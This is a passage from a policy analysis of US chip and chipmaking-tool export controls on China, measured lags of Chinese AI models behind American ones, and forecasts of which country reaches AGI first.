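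The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. The Senate version of the bill allows up to 90 more days, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods that rely on American technology.

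Lawmakers have softened the bill twice. They dropped a ban on cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures. They also replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement that toolmakers get American permission first. How much the second change matters depends on how readily officials approve the requests.

Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Congress began moving in July to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence package, and that Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains. Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include all three. Congress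 had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing tools.

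Dassen's argument resembles Huang's, but Chinese companies can already make usable AI chips and have yet to show that they can make usable immersion scanners in quantity. Extra demand won't help Chinese toolmakers until they have scanners to sell. The bill could still give them more incentive to try, because a law is harder to reverse than an agency's rule. A Chinese factory that expects the US to lift its restrictions in two years might wait to buy from ASML, but one facing a permanent ban has more reason to help a local supplier improve.

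Hindustan Times adds that lost Chinese sales would cut the research budgets that keep Western toolmakers ahead. It also warns of damage outside AI, since China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines.

### Without parts and servicing

A ban on new chipmaking machines leaves the installed ones running. Denying parts and servicing for those machines could reduce China's current output, but analysts disagree about how much.

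ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate advanced tools and replace parts, and some experts told ChinaTalk that the tools would stop working within a year without those staff. Multi-patterning wears the machines out faster, according to VietTimes. Bernstein's analysts thought the April version of the MATCH bill, written before lawmakers softened the servicing rules, would freeze China's advanced capacity at its current level and make existing equipment almost impossible to maintain, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*.

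ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop production. Most of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese, and the factories could hire them directly at higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine needs a new laser from time to time, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, and the bill is unclear about whether those companies could still deliver. Beijing RSLaser might supply a substitute, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of other parts.

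Output would therefore probably decline gradually. If missing parts mean a machine runs 60% of the time instead of 90%, it makes a third fewer exposures, and the factory needs 50% more machines to maintain output. SMIC could probably make up the shortfall for its AI chips by taking machines or parts from older production lines, so much of the loss might fall on makers of ordinary chips.

Cutting off servicing could also help Chinese toolmakers learn. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that the unserviced machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, an aspiring Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

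### Months and years

A change in chip sales can affect China's computing power within months, because the chips already exist or are in production. Controls on chipmaking tools take much longer. If the MATCH Act became law at the end of December 2026, the 150 days would end in late May 2027 and the extension in late August. If the rules then blocked a machine due in September 2027, China would start to miss that machine's chips in about November 2028, allowing six months to install and test it and using JP Morgan's figure of eight months to make an Ascend.

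| Control | Time until it changes China's compute | Likely Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Months | Buy Ascends, smuggle, rent abroad |
| High-bandwidth memory | About a year or more, once stockpiles run down | Expand CXMT, use slower memory |
| Parts and servicing | Months to years, as machines fail | Hire the engineers, copy the parts |
| New tools | About two years or more | Stockpile, then develop local tools |

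In the short run, the MATCH Act could even increase China's capacity. Negotiations with allies could take up to eight months, which would give Chinese companies time to stockpile as many DUV machines as ASML could supply, as they did with memory in 2024. Those machines would start to add to chip output in 2028, and the lack of later machines would limit output only after that.

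## How far does a shortage of computing power hold back Chinese AI?

In most tests in 2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones. The difference in computing power alone would suggest a lag of perhaps 9 to 14 months. Chinese developers reduce the lag by learning from American models, and the tests probably understate it.

### Three uses of compute

AI developers use chips to train new models, to run experiments that help them decide what to train, and to run finished models for users. A shortage hurts each use differently.

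The amount of computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed the developer gets, and the length of the run. A run that takes 100,000 chips three months would take 25,000 chips a year. Few developers would wait that long, because their methods would be out of date by the end. A developer short of chips therefore usually trains a smaller model or uses less data.

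Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that experiments, rather than final training runs, account for most compute spending at AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). A company with a tenth as many chips can test about a tenth as many ideas each month, or test more ideas at a smaller scale. Small tests can mislead, because some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute in large models than in small ones.

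A shortage of chips for running models limits how many people can use them, though it doesn't make the models worse. With an eighth of the chips, a company can generate about an eighth as many answers, so it earns less money to spend on the next model. It also has fewer chips for the many attempts that reinforcement learning requires.

A developer that puts nearly all its chips into one training run may bring its best model close to the American frontier, but it will serve fewer customers and test fewer ideas for the next model.

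### From a compute ratio to a delay

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose American developers have R times as much computing power as Chinese ones, both sides know the same algorithms, and effective compute grows by a factor of g every year on both sides. Chinese developers reach today's American level after T years, when growth has made up the factor of R:

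g^T = R, so T = ln R ÷ ln g

If hardware grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, both round numbers chosen for illustration, g is 15. The delay is then about 14 months with R = 25, roughly the ratio of Nvidia's 2026 output to Huawei's. It is about 9 months with R = 8, near the low end of the range once smuggled and rented chips count as Chinese.

| Yearly growth in effective compute (g) | Delay with R = 25 | Delay with R = 8 |
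|---|---|---|
| 3x (algorithms only) | 35 months | 23 months |
| 5x | 24 months | 16 months |
| 15x | 14 months | 9 months |
| 30x | 11 months | 7 months |

A shortage causes a longer delay when progress is slow, because the side that is behind takes longer to make up the difference. The delay also depends only weakly on the ratio R. At 15x growth, halving R removes about three months, whether it falls from 16 to 8 or from 4 to 2.

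The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal growth. If American effective compute grew 15x a year and Chinese effective compute only 10x, R would rise from 8 to 18 in two years, and the Chinese lag would grow from 9 months to 13. The model also assumes shared algorithms, so it underestimates the lag if Chinese developers learn American methods late. Finally, it treats each country as one developer and assumes that capability depends only on effective compute.

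The formula doesn't apply to running models, where a shortage of chips still limits a country after its developers have caught up in quality.

### Measured gaps

Most measurements of the gap give the time since an American model first did as well as the latest Chinese one. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023.

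The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, using nine benchmarks, two of which it describes as held-out and uncontaminated. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) estimated an ECI score for Moonshot's Kimi K3 the day after the model's announcement. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results.

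| Measurement | Models behind the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI, since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, ECI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, nine benchmarks, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| AISI, cyber only, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| scaling01, estimated ECI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
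| Epoch AI, furniture assembly, September 2026 | Open-weight models | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber only, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The open-weight figures are a reasonable guide to Chinese AI, because the leading open-weight models in these tests, GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, are Chinese. The two newest lags are longer than the four months Epoch AI found in May. But both come from narrow tests, so they don't show that the general gap has grown.

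AISI's result depends on the kind of task. On 70 short cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. It also warns that neither result predicts whether open-weight models will match the large jumps it saw in two American models in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

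In a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models "by a wide margin" on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The evidence is limited, since CAISI based K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

The size of the gap also depends on which index is used. For Kimi K3, scaling01 found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months using the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's index, which gives a lot of weight to short coding and agent tasks. A lead or lag on that index can change quickly. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), K3 ranked third in July and ninth by mid-September.

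The sources also disagree on the trend. CAISI finds that the gap is widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that Artificial Analysis's data show a fairly steady gap. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at a record low of around 3% in October. In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the lag could reach nine months.

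A small percentage difference in score can still mean months of work. Epoch AI's four-month gap is 8 ECI points, about 5% of the score that scaling01 estimated for Kimi K3. The number of months also depends on how fast a lab improves. By scaling01's figures, OpenAI would take almost seven months to gain 8 points at its average pace, and Anthropic would take less than four.

A lag measured on release day is also a poor guide to how long the Chinese developer will take to reach today's frontier. scaling01 extended the Chinese ECI trend and expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. This projected gap is longer than the 4.4 to 5.3 months above partly because Chinese scores have been rising more slowly than American ones.

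### Why is the gap smaller than the model predicts?

If effective compute grows 15x a year, a lag of four to eight months corresponds to an effective compute ratio of about 2.5 to 6, well below the 8 or 25 in the earlier examples.

The formula already assumes that both sides know the same algorithms, so shared research explains less of this than it might seem to. Without sharing, the lag would probably be longer than the formula predicts. A follower still skips some experiments because it knows which ideas worked. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. But American companies can copy Chinese ideas too, especially those published with open models.

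Distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers, helps Chinese developers more because they have better models to learn from. It gives them some of the benefit of the compute used to build those models. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times". If it makes a Chinese developer's compute three times as effective, the delay shrinks by about five months. The 9-month estimate falls to about 4 months and the 14-month estimate to about 9, close to the measured range.

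The threefold saving is only a plausible estimate. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as the upper limit on what distillation saves. Distillation can also take surprisingly little data. Researchers have distilled R1 with around 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models.

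Distillation works less well for small models and may produce good benchmark scores without equally broad ability. Developers also can't distil from a model that its owner keeps private, and they still need their own trial and error to teach a model to reason through long tasks.

Older Nvidia chips and rented capacity also lower the compute ratio. The lower ratio of 8 is therefore a better guide to the models tested so far, but it would be less reliable if the rentals stopped.

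The national ratio can also mislead because each country's compute is divided among companies. Suppose American developers have ten times as much compute as Chinese ones. If five American companies share theirs equally and one Chinese company gets half of China's, each American company has only four times as much as the Chinese one. So a country can partly make up for a shortage by concentrating its chips in fewer companies.

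The concentration argument doesn't seem to explain the success of China's startups, though. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. If the two spent about the same amount, Anthropic had roughly 20 times as much as either, and the formula gives a delay of about 13 months. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind on AISI's cyber tests. ByteDance, which has a large overseas cluster, fits the argument better.

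The remaining explanation is that the true gap is larger than the tests show. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones that developers can't train for, and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months could really be about eight, close to what the formula gives for a ratio of 8. Tests may also overstate the gap, according to the same analysis, because testers often run Chinese models through outside providers to keep their questions private, and the models may perform worse there.

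CAISI's test supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek described V4 Pro as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5. Comparing release dates can also understate the American lead. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, and scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the lead.

### Losing distillation and rented chips

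In late 2026 Chinese developers began to lose access to both American models and American chips. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation. The same month, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation campaigns, including some by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

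*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters article in The Business Times, reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Moonshot has also found it harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so it has started distilling from Google's and Meta's instead.

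The November rule on rented chips could do more damage. Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model every six months since July 2025, but expects each release would take 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas access. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the capacity available in China couldn't make up the shortfall.

If each release improves on the last by about the same amount, a 12-month interval between releases would halve Moonshot's rate of progress. Its lag of about five months would then grow by six months a year, reaching about 11 months after one year. This is a worst case, because BIS may grant licences, and Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe (where the rule also applies) and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

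These delays should help show how much Chinese progress depended on American help, but not whether distillation or chips mattered more. Z.ai's missed date suggests that distillation alone made some difference, since the company had planned the release for the month the chip rule took effect. However, a person familiar with the matter said the new chip limits could push GLM-5.5 into 2027, so from then on the two effects will be hard to separate.

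### Can Chinese developers train on Ascends?

Huawei's Ascend chips have so far been much more useful for running DeepSeek's models than for training them. DeepSeek failed to train R2 on them in 2025 but still used them to run the model, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. Analysts blamed the failure on Huawei's software, unstable chips and slow connections between them. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) adds that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's technology, so the company didn't choose the chips on technical merit alone.

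Training is harder than ordinary use because a single failed chip can force thousands of others to wait or return to an earlier saved point. A fault during ordinary use usually affects only the users on a few machines, who can resend their requests.

Inefficient chips matter less than failed runs in the delay formula. If software problems cut Ascend chips to half their expected performance, R doubles and the delay grows by three months at 15x growth. But if a developer can't finish a run on those chips, they contribute nothing to training, however many it has.

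There has been some progress on post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team said it had post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The Shenzhen government, which announced the result, said the team had adjusted all the model's parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The cluster was small, around 800 H100-equivalents, and someone else had already done the initial training. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

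Epoch AI considers Huawei's programming tools, CANN, years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and says Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. In September 2026 DeepSeek and Huawei released new tools for programming Huawei's Ascend chips. The tools are based on TileLang, which also supports Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips, so code written in it is easier to move between companies' chips. DeepSeek and Huawei tuned the tools on 128 linked Ascend 950s, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026). A frontier training run needs far more chips than that.

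The larger test should come with V5, which DeepSeek reportedly plans to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to a report in STAR Market Daily, and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, says the Ascend 950 would be the main training chip. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, says V5 would be the first large model for which DeepSeek did the initial training on Ascends. If V5 succeeds, it would show that Ascends can handle the whole process, though DeepSeek might still run experiments on Nvidia chips or distil from models trained on them.

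DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, a report on the Russian tech site MegaObzor, says DeepSeek wants them for running models. But they could also do a lot of training if the software worked. At 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, the chips could perform about 4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, around 100 times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train R1.

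The frontier has advanced since R1 came out in January 2025, so such a run wouldn't necessarily produce a leading model. DeepSeek also couldn't use the same chips to serve users during those 100 days. Even so, keeping the chips working together may be a bigger problem for DeepSeek's domestic training in 2027 than having enough of them.

### If AI does the research

Running AI systems that do AI research would be a fourth use for chips. A company could add AI researchers by running more copies of a model, without having to find and hire people. If each copy needed ten H100-equivalents, DeepSeek's planned site could run 8,000 copies. An American company with ten times the compute could run 80,000, and its copies might also be better researchers.

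Epoch AI thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stays the same. In April 2026 it judged the effect on research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected that to change within a few years.

In the delay model, suppose AI researchers double the yearly gain from algorithms in the United States, from threefold to sixfold, and American companies keep the new methods secret. American effective compute then grows 30x a year, while China's still grows 15x. After one year, an initial US-to-China ratio of 8 becomes 16. At their current pace, Chinese developers would then need about 12 months to reach the level the United States had at that point, up from 9 months at the start.

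The lag would hardly change if measured by how long ago American developers had reached China's current level. It would be just under 10 months, because American progress had been so fast. During rapid acceleration, Chinese models could therefore appear only slightly further behind in months while the gap in capability grew quickly.

Ten times as many AI researchers wouldn't make ten times as many discoveries, because they would repeat some of each other's work. If output rose with the square root of their number, they would make about three times as many. They would also need chips to test their ideas, and chips that are running AI researchers can't be used for experiments.

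Others think that ideas or data are scarcer than compute, in which case a shortage of chips matters less. DeepSeek's work supports the case for ideas. The company invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long conversations, and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Z.ai claims that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three to four times larger. If the design cut compute by the same factor, it would shorten the delay given by the formula by five or six months, at least until American companies copied it.

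Epoch AI doubts that companies short of compute will out-invent the leaders for long. Many of the most important advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips. Those companies could also pay for the best researchers, so this doesn't prove that chips made the difference. But any researcher needs compute to test ideas, most of which don't work.

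Z.ai's delay in November is some evidence that data matters, since the company was apparently short of both chips and good answers to train on. But developers can use compute to make some kinds of data. A company with a strong model can have it attempt millions of problems and keep the solutions that pass a test. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but less well for tasks where someone has to judge the result or wait months to see it.

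AI systems that can do research would change this argument too. If good ideas are scarce and AI can produce them, a company with more chips can get more ideas, and compute matters more than it does now. Compute would matter less only if progress depended mainly on things chips can't supply, such as results from slow physical experiments or data that only human experts can provide.

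## How likely is China to reach AGI first, and how does the date matter?

Hardly anyone has published a probability that a Chinese developer will reach AGI first. The large forecasting sites have questions on which company will reach AGI first or when AGI will arrive, and their figures imply that China's chance is below 25%. Most of these forecasts don't mention chips. The date of AGI also matters because China's chip industry will probably be much stronger in 2037 than in 2028, although that may help China less than it seems.

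### Published probabilities

The closest forecast to whether China will reach AGI first is *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. In November 2025, 61 forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. That left 26% for everyone else, including Meta, xAI, government projects and all Chinese developers.

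Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a play-money market, implies a lower maximum probability for a Chinese developer, about 19%. Every company it names is American, and in the same month its traders gave 10% to "another specific company" and 9% to a government or coalition of governments. If nobody reaches AGI by 2030, the market pays out on whoever has made the most progress, so it partly measures who will be ahead at the end of 2029. Another Manifold market has a title about China or the United States being first, but it resolves YES if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, so it doesn't compare their chances.

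The best-known estimate from a named expert comes from Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models. In January 2026 he gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. He called even 20% "highly optimistic", as OODA Loop's *China AI has ‘less than 20%’ chance to exceed US* reports. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) describes the forecast more narrowly, as the chance of leapfrogging the leaders through fundamental breakthroughs. Chips clearly played a part in the forecast, since executives at the same conference cited limited computing capacity and export controls, and estimated that American infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger.

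Lin was talking about companies overtaking one another, not about reaching AGI first. A Chinese company could lead for a month in 2029 and fall behind again before anyone built AGI. The chance that a Chinese company is ahead when AGI is built should therefore be lower than his figure, at least if AGI arrives by about 2031.

An older analysis, *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*, reported 70% confidence that the United States was "much more likely" to build transformative AI before China, especially within 5 to 15 years. A reader pointed out that the 70% is confidence in a claim about likelihood, so the remaining 30% is not China's chance of building it first.

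Other forecasts cover related outcomes, such as which country will have the largest or top-ranked model. Metaculus' *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035?* (2024) stood at 25% in October 2025, with a range of 15% to 50%, but only 17 people had answered, and the largest model may not be the most capable. In June 2026, Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?* put the chance of a Chinese model topping one popular ranking before 2027 at 12%. The State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicted that a Chinese lab would top a major leaderboard, but by July 2026 none had taken and held first place on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes.

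| Source | Date | What it measures | Forecasters | Figure | Does it involve chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Who develops the first AGI | 61 | At most 26% for China | Not in the question |
| Manifold | November 2025 | Who first reveals human-level AGI | Apparently 60 | At most 19% for China | Not in the question |
| Lin (The Decoder) | January 2026 | A Chinese company surpasses the American leaders in 3–5 years | 1 | Under 20% | Yes |
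| Metaculus | October 2025 | China has the largest model in 2035 | 17 | 25% | Indirectly, since large models need many chips |
| Solflare | June 2026 | A Chinese model ranks first before 2027 | Not stated | 12% | Not in the question |

In June 2026, on one of Metaculus's questions about Chinese chips, 70 forecasters gave a 90% chance that a Chinese firm would place a large order for domestic AI chips before 2027. But none of these forecasts includes an estimate of how much a given number of chips would change China's odds of reaching AGI first.

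The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100.

### China's share of compute in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. The scenario's compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), doesn't give a probability that China will reach AGI first either, but it gives detailed assumptions about Chinese computing power. It estimates the world's stock of AI chips, then works out who owns and uses them.

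Dean estimates that China's four largest technology companies owned 9% of the world's compute in 2024. Another 9% was owned outside the United States and China, and he assumes that Chinese developers use about half of it because so much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore, which brings China's share to about 14%. He expects that share to stay near 13% through 2027, with domestic chips about three years behind Nvidia's and smuggling continuing under poorly enforced controls.

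The big change is in the share of its chips that China devotes to AGI development, which Dean expects to rise to 90% as China unifies its compute into a single national effort. He gives two different figures for the starting share, 20% and 40%.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, H100-equivalents | 8.5 million | 100 million |
| Share Chinese developers use | 14% | about 13% |
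| Share China uses for AGI development | 2–3% | 12% |
| Share the leading American company uses | 5% | 20% |

China is far behind chip for chip. But by this projection, a national effort that pooled the country's computing power would have about 12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, 60% of the roughly 20 million the leading American company would have.

Evidence from 2026 suggests a smaller Chinese share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that this share had fallen over time. The estimate isn't directly comparable to Dean's 13%, because Epoch AI counts ownership, while Dean's figure includes chips that Chinese developers rent abroad.

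A rough sum using the earlier estimates in this report brings them closer. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and American and Chinese designers were on course to add about 38 million in 2026. For China:

- Chips it owned at the end of 2025: 1 million
- Chinese-designed chips in 2026: 1.3 million
- Nvidia chips in IDC's count for early 2026: 0.1 to 0.7 million
- Smuggled chips in 2026: 0.2 to 1 million
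- Rented capacity: 1 million

China's estimated total for the end of 2026 is 3.6 to 5 million H100-equivalents, or 6% to 9% of a world stock of about 58 million. Dean's assumptions imply about 5.2 million for China at that date, out of a projected world stock of 40 million. China may therefore have nearly as much compute as he expected but a smaller share, because American production grew faster.

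Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later forecast that borrows from AI 2027, seems to support a higher share. It reports that the AI Futures Project assumes China has 11% of global compute in 2026 and almost 16% by the end of the decade. It calls 11% plausible because the figure is close to an estimate of 11.5% from Epoch AI's data, but that estimate measures power consumption in gigawatts. China's chips use more electricity for the same work, so its share of power is larger than its share of computing speed.

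The 16% also looks high compared with Epoch AI's optimistic case, in which Huawei makes 12% to 18% as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia does in 2028. Assuming other Chinese and American designers add to these totals in the same proportions as in 2026, China would make 11% to 15% of the world's new compute in 2030 if American output stayed at its 2028 level, and 6% to 8% if American output only doubled over those two years. China would have to import or rent the rest to reach 16%.

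### Does a later date favour China?

China may have a better chance of reaching AGI first if AGI takes longer to develop, because its supply of memory, chipmaking tools and chips should improve with time, and it has enough electricity to run as many chips as it could make.

romeo (2025), in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario on LessWrong, works this out in unusual detail. The author, probably Dean himself, wrote it over three Sundays and warns that it isn't very well researched. In the story, Chinese companies mass-produce their own DUV machines capable of 7 nm by the end of 2027 and EUV machines by early 2031. By then China's output of AI compute is half that of the Western supply chain, up from a tenth six years earlier. China overtakes it in 2034, helped by robots that build and run its factories. An H100-equivalent then costs a Chinese developer $500 and an American one $2,500.

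In this scenario, AI systems that can do all the coding at AI companies arrive at the start of 2033, and there are two versions of what follows. In one, a new algorithm takes an American company to superintelligence within months. In the other, progress takes about two more years because the systems need to learn on the job, and China wins by producing more chips and deploying more AI systems. The speed of progress after coding is automated could therefore matter as much as the date, because fast progress favors whoever already has the most chips, while slower progress gives China time to manufacture more.

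The chip timetable is optimistic. The author now sees about a 70% chance that lithography will progress more slowly than the timetable assumes. Epoch AI expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive only after 2030.

Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei's output only about doubles each year from 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow slightly faster than that from 2026 to 2028, so Huawei would gain on Nvidia by 2030 only if Nvidia's growth slowed after 2028.

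No published forecast of Chinese AI compute extends far beyond 2030. Goldman Sachs' forecast reaches 2035, but only for wafers. Suppose Nvidia produces 7 times as much compute as Huawei in 2030, which is Epoch AI's figure if Nvidia's output stops growing after 2028. If Nvidia's output instead keeps doubling each year, it would be about 25 times Huawei's. The years below are a simple extrapolation of when Huawei would match Nvidia's annual output, depending on how much faster Huawei's output grows.

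| Gap in 2030 | Huawei's yearly growth factor is 1.3 times Nvidia's | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7x | 2037 | 2035 | 2033 |
| 25x | 2042 | 2038 | 2035 |

In romeo's story, China closes the gap in chip output by a factor of 1.3 a year up to 2031, so if Nvidia doubled its output in a year, Huawei would have to multiply its own by 2.6. Even after matching Nvidia's annual output, China would need several more years to match the stock of chips American developers had already built up.

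Parity isn't necessary for China to be first, but these dates suggest that compute alone gives it little help before the mid-2030s.

While chips are scarce, electricity has little effect on who reaches AGI first. Dean projects that the average AI data centre will need about 700 watts per H100-equivalent in 2026. If Huawei's systems need 2.5 times as much, its 2026 output would use about 1.5 gigawatts, and the high end of the 2030 case would use about 30 gigawatts. China could gain more from an electricity shortage in the United States, where Dean expects AI to need 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027, about 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. But American companies can build data centres abroad, as they do in romeo's story when domestic power runs short.

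Higher AI revenue may also give the United States an advantage over time. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If that continues, American companies can keep buying more chips and widen their lead. While a delay in AGI would give Chinese factories time to expand, American companies could use the same time to invest.

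The remaining gap could also delay the follower longer if AGI comes late because progress has slowed. When effective compute grows only 3x a year, a gap of about 4-fold delays a follower by a little over a year, about as long as a 25-fold gap does at 15x growth.

A better reason to expect China's odds to rise with time holds even if Chinese factories don't catch up. If huge amounts of compute were enough to produce AGI, American companies would probably get there early. The longer they fail, the more likely it is that AGI also requires something else, such as a new idea, better data or experience with robots in the real world. China's shortage of chips would then matter less.

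### A worked example

The chance that China is first depends on when AGI arrives and on China's chances in each period:

P(China first) = the sum over periods of P(AGI arrives in that period) × P(China first, if AGI arrives then)

The numbers below are assumptions that show how the calculation works, not estimates. The two sets of weights represent the views of someone who expects AGI soon and someone who expects it later.

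| Period | Chance China is first, if AGI arrives then | Early weights | Late weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 5% | 70% | 20% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| 2035 or later | 35% | 10% | 55% |
| **Total chance that China is first** | | **10%** | **24%** |

With the early weights, the sum is 3.5% + 3% + 3.5% = 10%. The two people's totals differ by more than a factor of two, even though they agree about China's chances in every period.

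Readers can account for export policy by adjusting one figure at a time. Chip sales take effect quickly, so they mainly raise the 5% figure, while tool controls take effect slowly and mainly lower the 35% figure.

| Change | Total with early weights | Total with late weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 24% |
| Chip sales raise the figure before 2030 from 5% to 12% | about 15% | about 25% |
| Tool controls cut the figure for 2035 or later from 35% to 20% | 8.5% | about 16% |

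Chip sales therefore matter more if AGI is expected soon, and chipmaking tools matter more if it is expected late. But this pattern comes from the chances assumed for each period. If China's chance of reaching AGI first were 15% in every period, its overall chance would be 15% regardless of when AGI was expected.

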